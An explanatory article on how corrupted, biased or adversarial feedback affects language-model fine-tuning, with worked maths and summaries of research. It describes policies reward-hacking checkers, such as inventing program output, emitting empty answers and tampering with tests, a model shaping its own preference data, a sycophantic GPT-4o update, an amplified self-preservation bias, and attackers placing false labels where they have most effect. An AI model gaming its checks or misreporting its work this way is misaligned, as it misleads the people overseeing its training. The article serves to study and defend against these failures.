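# Safeguards for fine-tuning when the training feedback is corrupted or adversarial

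## How feedback changes a model during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model, usually a language model, to make it behave in a particular way, such as answering questions politely or writing code that runs. Developers steer it with feedback, which can come from people comparing the model's answers, users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or a program checking whether a sum is right. The training software turns these judgements into small changes to the model. The software has no other information about what the developers want, so if the feedback is mistaken or falsified, the model learns from it just as it would from correct feedback. Safeguards include using training methods that tolerate some wrong labels, limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model, averaging saved copies of the model, and reverting to an earlier version.

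### Parameters, steps and checkpoints

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the standard fine-tuning recipe started, had 175 billion of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which means a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

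At each step of training, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower a numerical objective. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps than the original training. For OLMo 2, an open language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning, with 256 prompts per batch.

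Fine-tuning can noticeably change a model's behaviour without changing most of its parameters. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained small add-on matrices amounting to less than 0.1% of a text model's parameters and kept the rest fixed. On one dataset of provocative prompts, the share of responses that a judging model rated harmless rose from 75.5% to 98.2%.

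A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. Teams save checkpoints at intervals so they can recover from crashes, compare versions and keep the best. Checkpoints also let them undo bad updates. The parameters at step 1,500 are the starting values plus the sum of 1,500 updates, and each update depended on the parameters left by the earlier ones. Subtracting a bad update afterwards therefore doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it. The team has to restore a checkpoint saved before the bad update or repeat the training.

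### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its familiar form when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, as Lambert describes, but the stages of the 2022 recipe are still recognisable in these newer methods.

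Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text instead of answering it. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce another about the capital of Germany. Ouyang and colleagues therefore collected demonstrations of good answers from about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 to predict them token by token, on about 13,000 prompts. At this stage the demonstrations themselves are the feedback, and training makes each one more probable, whether it is good or bad.

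Demonstrations give the model examples of what to write, and comparisons also give it examples of what to avoid. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each labeled with the better output. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even honest labels contain a good deal of disagreement.

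The next stage compresses these labels into a reward model, a model that gives any output a single score. Its builders usually take a language model and replace the last layer with one that produces one number, r. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If output a scores 2 and output b scores 1, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that people will choose output a about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

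Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label in favour of a and 1.31 for a label in favour of b. The steepness of the loss, which determines how strongly a label shifts the scores, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An unexpected label therefore shifts the scores almost three times as strongly as an expected one, whether the labeller noticed something the scores didn't reflect or just clicked the wrong button.

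A trained reward model predicts people's choices only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Sidahmed and colleagues report between 77% and 83% for fully fine-tuned reward models on three text datasets. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people, which no reward model could remove, but these figures don't show how much.

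### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is what developers want outputs to be judged by, and nobody ever observes it in full. Training instead uses a score called the proxy reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the true reward as R\* and aim for a policy whose outputs have a high expected R\*. Since they have no access to R\*, they train the policy to maximise the expected proxy reward, here written R.

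The training signal can differ from the developers' goal by design. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first when they labelled training data. For the final evaluation, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The team knew about this gap and left the harder design decisions to later work.

### The policy-gradient update

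The last stage is reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. At each step the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the software updates the policy's parameters, θ. In its simplest form, known as REINFORCE, the update for a prompt s and an output a is

change in θ = α · (R(s, a) − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes output a more probable for prompt s. The bracketed term is the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline b(s), typically the average score of several outputs for the same prompt. The learning rate α sets the step size. The update raises the probability of outputs that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

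The formula comes from differentiating the expected score for a prompt, which is the sum of π(a | s) · R(s, a) over all possible outputs a. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(a | s) · R(s, a). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average of R · ∇ log π over outputs sampled from the policy. Subtracting from R a baseline that is the same for every output leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. The derivation holds whether or not R resembles R\*.

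For example, suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6, the policy produces four answers, and a program scores each answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In one case the key lists the correct answer, 102, and in the other it wrongly lists 112.

| Sampled answer | Score, right key | Advantage | Score, wrong key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
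| 112 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the wrong key, the update makes 112 more probable and 102 less probable. The push towards 112 is stronger than the push each correct answer received under the right key, because a lone success is further above the average. If the program instead passes or fails all four answers, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't change the policy. Adding the same bonus to every score also has no effect. An error can mislead the policy through this update only if it favours some outputs over others.

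Algorithms used in practice add refinements. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, estimates its baseline with an additional network and stops pushing an output's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion in the favoured direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in the training of reasoning models, uses the average score over a group of outputs to the same prompt, as in the table, and also rescales the advantages by their spread. These refinements make the steps less noisy and less drastic, but they don't check whether the score is right. Ouyang and colleagues also added a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

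### Other sources of feedback

In mathematics and programming, developers often use a rule-based checker as the proxy instead of a learned reward model. The checker compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs tests on the code. Training with such a checker is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues point out that these rules typically score format as well as correctness, because the program has to find the answer before it can check it.

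When many different answers would be acceptable, as with a proof, a judge model can do the scoring. This is a language model that receives the question, a description of the criteria and perhaps the correct answer, then writes a verdict that the software converts into a score. One widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the responses, evidently because its writers expected both to sway the verdict.

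User ratings come from people using a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the existing reward signals. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it does not isolate how much the ratings contributed. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good before the launch, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

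Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines an implicit score for each output,

r(a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

which measures how far the policy has raised the output's probability above that given by a fixed reference model, π_ref; β is a constant that the developers choose. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices become probable. Each update widens the gap between the preferred output and the rejected one, and the push is strongest where the policy currently ranks the pair the other way round. A wrong label therefore acts on the policy directly, and with most force where the policy had the order right.

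DPO also differs from reinforcement learning in when the feedback arrives. It generates no new answers during fine-tuning, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. In its basic form, all the comparisons exist before training starts, so a team can inspect them first. In reinforcement learning, new outputs are scored throughout the run, and the quality of the scores can change during training.

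### A run that goes wrong at step 1,000

In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes an assistant by reinforcement learning, with a judge model supplying the proxy reward, and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Through step 1,000 the feedback is sound, though not perfect, in that the outputs scoring above average are mostly the ones the true reward would favour. From step 1,001 onwards, without the developers being told, the feedback systematically favours worse outputs. Somebody may have tampered with the judge's instructions, or a routine software change may have broken them.

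The people training the model can see the average proxy reward. It was rising before step 1,000 and may well keep rising, because each update still makes outputs that score above average more likely. The true reward begins to fall, but they can't see it. The model's behaviour doesn't change suddenly either, because a single step moves the parameters very little. The damage builds up over the following steps.

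Suppose somebody raises the alarm at step 1,400. The detection delay, the number of steps between the start of the corruption and the alarm, is 400. The checkpoint from step 1,000 contains no bad updates, the one from step 1,100 contains 100, and the latest contains 400. The checkpoint files all have the same size and format, and the developers have no record of when the feedback went wrong.

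## Kinds of corrupted feedback

Feedback is corrupted when it differs from what the true reward would give, whatever the cause. A tired labeller, a faulty checker and a saboteur can all put the same wrong label into a dataset. The cause still matters because it affects whether more feedback will help and whether the errors will change as the policy changes.

| Kind | Who or what chooses the errors | Do they average out with more data? | Do they depend on the current policy? |
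|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Chance | Largely, if fewer than half the labels are wrong | No |
| Systematic bias | Shared habits of labellers, their instructions, or a software fault | No | The bias itself doesn't, but the policy affects how often it matters |
| Errors the policy exploits (reward hacking) | Training, which favours outputs that the proxy overrates | Only if new labels cover the policy's current outputs and judge them correctly | Yes |
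| Falsification by an adversary | Someone who wants to change what the model learns | Not if the adversary keeps control of the same share of the data | Only if the adversary can watch the training |
| Feedback shaped by the model | The policy's own outputs, which supply the material that people judge | Not while the outputs keep the same pattern | Yes |

### Telling the kinds apart

Random mistakes come from misclicks, lapses of attention and hasty reading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 using labellers' choices of the best of four outputs. On a task that called for cheerful story continuations, two labellers picked the same output 38% of the time and two of the researchers 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. These figures don't measure the rate of mistakes, since careful people can also disagree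 about four similar texts. If the mistakes favour no particular kind of output, they cancel out over many labels and the better output wins most of its comparisons.

A systematic bias pushes many labels the same way. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Labellers chose the first three sentences of a text over a human-written summary 89% of the time. Copying those sentences involves no training, so the policy didn't cause this preference. Collecting more labels from the same people would have measured the bias more precisely without correcting it. OpenAI suspected that user ratings favoured flattery in the GPT-4o update, which would be a bias of the same kind.

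Researchers can also build a bias into simulated labellers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a short-sighted labeller to compare the movements of simulated robots. It gives each moment only 30% to 70% as much weight as the moment after it. If it misjudges a pair, it makes the same mistake every time it compares that pair.

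In reward hacking, the policy gains proxy reward through the proxy's errors without gaining true reward. A proxy that badly overrates certain outputs may do no harm as long as the policy never produces them, but training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including those scored high by mistake. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews to score how positive a continuation was. Without a KL penalty, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

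Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs can correct errors of this sort, but they don't remove a bias that the labellers share. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, using newly labelled outputs. The labellers were already biased towards copying, and the policy learned to exploit this. With 60,000 labels collected in this way, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

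Adversarial feedback comes from someone who wants to change what the model learns. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) gives click fraud in online advertising and malicious users of recommendation systems as examples. Bukharin and colleagues imagine annotators who mark hate speech as desirable while labelling data for a moderation system. An adversary can put false labels where they have the most effect. Suppose 150 of 10,000 comparisons concern a certain company. If 1% of all labels flip at random, one or two of the 150 will be wrong. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels can flip 100 of the 150, and most of what the model learns about the company will be false. A dataset a hundred times larger doesn't help if the attacker still controls 1% of it.

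The policy can also affect feedback without anyone falsifying a label, because it writes the outputs that people compare. In an earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs. Quality checks also suffered because the labelling company had taken its test questions, which had known answers, from the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, these questions could be told apart from the real ones.

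### Formal models of corruption

Mathematical guarantees for a training method hold only for the kind of corruption that its designers assumed. The simplest assumption is a constant flip rate. In the version by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, a person first chooses between two outputs, and chance then reverses the label with probability ε, which is the same for every pair and lies below one half. If people prefer output a with probability p, the dataset names a as the winner with probability

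(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. Output a still wins most of the time, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the recorded labels would give a score difference of about 1.0 instead of the true 2.2. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.2. Averaging therefore recovers the order of the two outputs, but recovering the size of their score difference requires correcting for ε.

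For their corrected version of DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ε) · √(d / n),

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. The proof covers a simplified class of policies. At ε = 0.3 the first factor is 2.5, so it takes 6.25 times as much data to reach the same bound as with clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the bound is infinite. The theory also assumes that the developers know ε, which in practice they have to estimate by trying several values.

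Researchers still commonly test methods by randomly flipping labels at a fixed rate. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ordinary DPO trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels when the flip rate was 10%, and 34.5% when it was 30%.

People make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Bukharin and colleagues simulate this with a labeller who prefers a to b with probability σ((r(a) − r(b)) / τ). If the true difference in reward is 2, the labeller picks the better output 88% of the time at τ = 1 and 66% of the time at τ = 3. If the difference is 6, this rises to over 99% and 88%, so errors are more likely on close calls. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each example its own flip probability, estimated from the length of the outputs, how improbable they are under the model, and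 how far apart their implicit rewards are. When the estimate exceeds one half, the label is more likely wrong than right, and the method can reverse the direction of learning for that example.

Label flips that depend on the example are more realistic than flips at a constant rate, but Xu and colleagues' version still leaves out common biases. Its features stay the same when the two outputs are swapped, so it can represent people making more mistakes when one answer is much longer than the other. But a labeller who always prefers the longer answer doesn't fit the model, because that person errs only when the shorter answer is better.

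Neither approach is designed for an attacker who can choose which examples to change and how. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes what it calls Huber contamination, in which an attacker inspects the finished dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the labels, the recorded features of the outputs or both. Here ε is a share of the data, no longer a probability. The paper bounds how much expected reward the learned policy loses compared with a good one. When the data cover all relevant situations well, the bound grows roughly in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, it grows with √ε or even with the fourth root of ε. In the fourth-root case, cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound only about three times smaller. A larger dataset doesn't bring any of these bounds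 to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues obtain a more favourable result by assuming sparse outliers. They add a term δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison i:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + δᵢ)

The term δ is zero for most comparisons, but for the others it can take any value within a fixed limit, including one chosen by an adversary. If option *a* scores 1 point less than option *b*, people should choose *a* 27% of the time, but with δ = 4 they choose it 95% of the time. With s affected comparisons out of n, the bound on the squared error of the learned reward contains a term proportional to s/n. This error term vanishes with more data only if s grows more slowly than n, for example from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million. If the attacker always controls 1% of the labels, the error term does not shrink, much as in the results of Mandal and colleagues. Sparse outliers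 are therefore a plausible assumption for a few malicious accounts on a growing platform, but not for a contractor who supplies a fixed share of all labels.

These models mostly concern a dataset that exists before training. For learning that continues as feedback comes in, theorists often use a total corruption budget C. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that picks two options in each of T rounds and receives a label saying which is better. An adversary sees the pair and the honest label, decides whether to flip it, and may do so at most C times. The authors measure regret, the reward lost over all rounds because the learner didn't always pick the best option. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

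d · √T + d · C,

where d is the number of features that describe an option. They also prove that no method can do much better. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round. A thousand flips are 10% of the feedback after 10,000 rounds but only 0.1% after a million, so the effect of a fixed budget fades. If C grows in proportion to T, the average loss remains.

Other versions change what the adversary knows and what the budget limits. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), the adversary knows the learner's policy and the past but not the learner's current choice, and C limits the total size of the distortions to a numerical reward. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the adversary must choose in advance which rounds to corrupt. All these guarantees require C to be limited. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) treats each option as a self-interested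 agent, sets no limit on manipulation, and points out that budget-based guarantees then become vacuous. Reward hacking raises a similar difficulty, because once a policy finds a loophole, every output can receive a false score, and C grows with each step of training.

### The sign error

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a run in which a bug reversed the reward. Its intended training score for an output a to a prompt s was

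r(a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the language model from which reinforcement learning started. A model used in this way is called the anchor. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor (the KL divergence), and β sets the cost of moving.

Reversing this whole expression would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the anchor, which usually produces incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out for that term. In effect, the run maximised

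−r(a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Training pushed the policy towards the outputs that the reward model rated worst, while still penalizing departures from natural language. Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even when the mood was positive, so the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

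The text stayed fluent because the optimal policy for the reversed score still depends on the anchor's probabilities. It gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · e^(−r(a)/β). With β = 1, suppose the anchor gives a cheerful sentence a probability of 0.01 and an explicit one 0.001, and the reward model scores them 2 and −3. Their weights are then about 0.0014 and 0.020, so the explicit sentence becomes about 15 times as probable as the cheerful one. Gibberish might score even lower, say −5, but if its probability under the anchor is 10⁻²⁰, its weight is only about 10⁻¹⁸.

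This systematic error came from a software fault, not from the labellers or the reward model. It didn't depend on the policy, and better labels would have made it worse by identifying the worst outputs more reliably. The equivalent flip rate, ε, was 1, well outside the range that Chowdhury and colleagues allow. The result was so consistently bad because fully reversed feedback contains as much information as correct feedback, whereas the policy would have learned nothing at a flip rate of one half. An attacker with access to the code could have made the same change with the same result.

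The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop training, just as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

### Alignment tampering

In the sign error, the software misused sound judgements. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines a case in which the software works as intended and the better answer wins the comparisons, yet the model still learns something its developers don't want. The paper uses the term "alignment tampering" for any process in which a model under training influences the preference data so that RLHF reinforces an undesired behaviour. The model doesn't need to know that it is in training. Alignment tampering differs from reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward.

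To create the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to give two types of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". One type was helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. The word "AI" stands in for any unwanted bias. It appeared in 42.4% of answers to prompts containing "can you", compared with 11.8% of answers to other prompts.

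The link between quality and bias first appeared in the preference data. The team sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs only the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. Twenty people who labelled 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

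The reward model learned from these pairs alone. Bradley-Terry training lowers the loss by scoring winners above losers, and giving extra points for "AI" lowered the loss on hundreds of pairs for each one on which it raised the loss. The labels recorded which answer was better but not why. On new pairs with similar content, the trained reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 tended to prefer the answer without it when judging such pairs directly.

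Reinforcement learning then passed the bias on to the policy. PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, and DPO produced the same result. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, raised the share from 20% to 60% at N = 16 without changing the policy. The answers also won more comparisons against those of the starting policy, so a developer who tracked only general quality would have seen an improvement.

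Further experiments isolated what the effect depends on:

- When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-N sampling still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both types were about equally good, the share didn't rise.
- Without the trigger words, so that the link held for all prompts, the share rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.
- Four reward models from other developers preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. They still increased its share, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it.
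- Two other models without the link also picked up some of the bias after PPO with reward models trained on the tampered data. In Qwen3-4B the share roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 21.4%, while in Llama-3.2-3B it grew only from 11.0% to 15.0%.
- Mixing the biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset was enough to produce the effect once they made up 5% of it.

Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, among them sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and a tendency towards self-preservation.

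The formal models fit such data poorly because they define corruption as wrong labels or altered records. If the better answer wins every comparison, then ε, s and C are all zero, and a method that finds and removes wrong labels has nothing to remove. The corruption appears only in the proxy reward, which is higher for answers with the keyword because the better answers tended to contain it. Collecting more pairs from the same policy repeats the pattern. When Hahm and colleagues labelled new outputs after each round of training and trained a new reward model on all the data, the bias kept growing quickly for three rounds and was largely suppressed only in the fifth. By then, both answers in most of the new pairs contained the keyword, so these pairs no longer favoured it, but answer quality also improved more slowly than before. With two reward models designed to resist reward hacking, the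 share of biased answers reached at most 59% and 67%, again with smaller gains in quality.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. As a sign that such links can arise unintentionally, they cite other researchers' finding that reward models trained on data about truthfulness showed a political bias. An adversary could also plant such a link, for instance by manipulating training data, which would make the feedback adversarial as well as shaped by the model.

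## What corrupted feedback does to a model

How much corruption a model can withstand depends heavily on the kind of corruption. One model learned mathematics well even though the verdicts on 40% of its training questions were reversed. Another lost nearly all its accuracy at adding decimals because of an error that affected few outputs at the start of training.

### How accurate a checker has to be

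Take a checker that gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. A right answer therefore earns TPR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is

J = TPR − FPR,

which statisticians call Youden's index.

Suppose a share q of the policy's answers to a prompt are right. The average score, which serves as the baseline, is q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR. Subtracting it from each expected score gives the expected advantages:

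right answers: (1 − q) · J

wrong answers: −q · J

A checker's errors multiply the average advantages of right and wrong answers by the same factor, J, which is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). If half the answers are right, a perfect checker gives right answers an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. A checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6, so the advantages shrink to +0.3 and −0.3, and training still favours right answers, but only 60% as strongly. With a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.5, J is −0.1 and the advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, so the policy slowly learns to give wrong answers. When J is zero, both advantages average zero and training favours neither.

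If each verdict is reversed at random with probability ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, which also appears in the error bound for noisy preference labels. GRPO also divides the advantages by the scores' standard deviation, but this makes little difference here, since the first checker delivers 61% of the clean signal instead of 60%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation to a whole training run. In their model, the share of wrong answers changes at a rate proportional to

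−(J / σ) · q² · (1 − q)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. As long as J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the checker is. At a J of 0.5, this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If the policy never produces a right answer, q is zero and nothing changes. Adding a KL penalty stops the process before the wrong answers disappear, and the smaller J is, the earlier it stops.

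To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly falsified the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. These are its averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each:

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
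| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. But J didn't fully determine the results, since accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J of 0.3. The collapse in the last row is also surprisingly severe for a J only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering J further. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy feedback would have caught up with the clean one.

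Results from other teams vary more than the formula suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, where J is still 0.4. Another team found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the team's training settings, which included a KL penalty but left out clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability.

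### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that real checkers are mostly deterministic, so they give the same answer the same verdict every time. If a checker's mistakes depend on some visible feature of the output, the policy can learn to produce that feature.

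Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true reward. They built each error into an otherwise perfect checker and trained two small open models from different families:

- Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy.
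- Rejecting right answers in one common format also only slowed learning, because the models gave up the format and then received correct feedback.
- Accepting answers that were merely close made accuracy level off too low. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer, and equal scores gave the policy nothing more to learn from.
- Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word had different effects depending on the word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off, at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's account. With "python", it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

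The models changed their answers to fit the word. With "Certainly", they wrote a polite opening followed by mostly correct working. With "python", they wrote a program and made up its output without running it.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even when J starts high. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs contain "python" and are all wrong, while 40% of its other outputs are right. The checker passes every right answer and every output containing "python", but nothing else. It therefore passes only about 3% of wrong answers, and J is 0.97. Outputs with the keyword always score 1 and the others average 0.4, so training makes the keyword more common. Once 98% of outputs contain it, accuracy has dropped from 39% to under 1%. The false-positive rate is now about 99% and J is close to zero, though it was never negative. Measuring the checker's error rate at the start of training would not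 have revealed the problem.

Similar failures occur with judge models that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept phrases that typically open a reasoned answer. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the policy learned to produce them.

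A lenient checker doesn't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with test suites that naturally let some faulty programs through but still separate good programs from bad ones on average. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families. Still, close to half of the reward for programs that only the weak tests accepted went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where an inspection before training could have predicted the problem.

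The policy's existing behaviour also affects whether it finds an exploitable error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating by tampering with the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps and their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

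### Wrong answer keys and random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, improved almost as much when trained with incorrect answers in the answer key as with correct ones. They took the incorrect answers from the model's own mistakes. The improvement is surprising because a key that is always wrong never rewards a right answer, so it should teach the model nothing useful.

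Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the comparison software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. The model trained on them scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

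On its first attempt at each problem, the model trained only on wrong answers still did better than before training, but no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. It had probably learned the expected format and little mathematics. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the original model. Zhu and Kang believe that training had strengthened the mistakes it already tended to make. When the answer key consisted of random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's.

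They also studied unintentional human errors. In a sample of 600 database questions from a widely used training set, they found and corrected mistakes in 372. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the uncorrected sample than on the corrected one.

Their correction doesn't explain the results Shao and colleagues got when they assigned rewards at random, without an answer key. J is zero in this case, yet Gupta and Joshi report that the same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model's improvement also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

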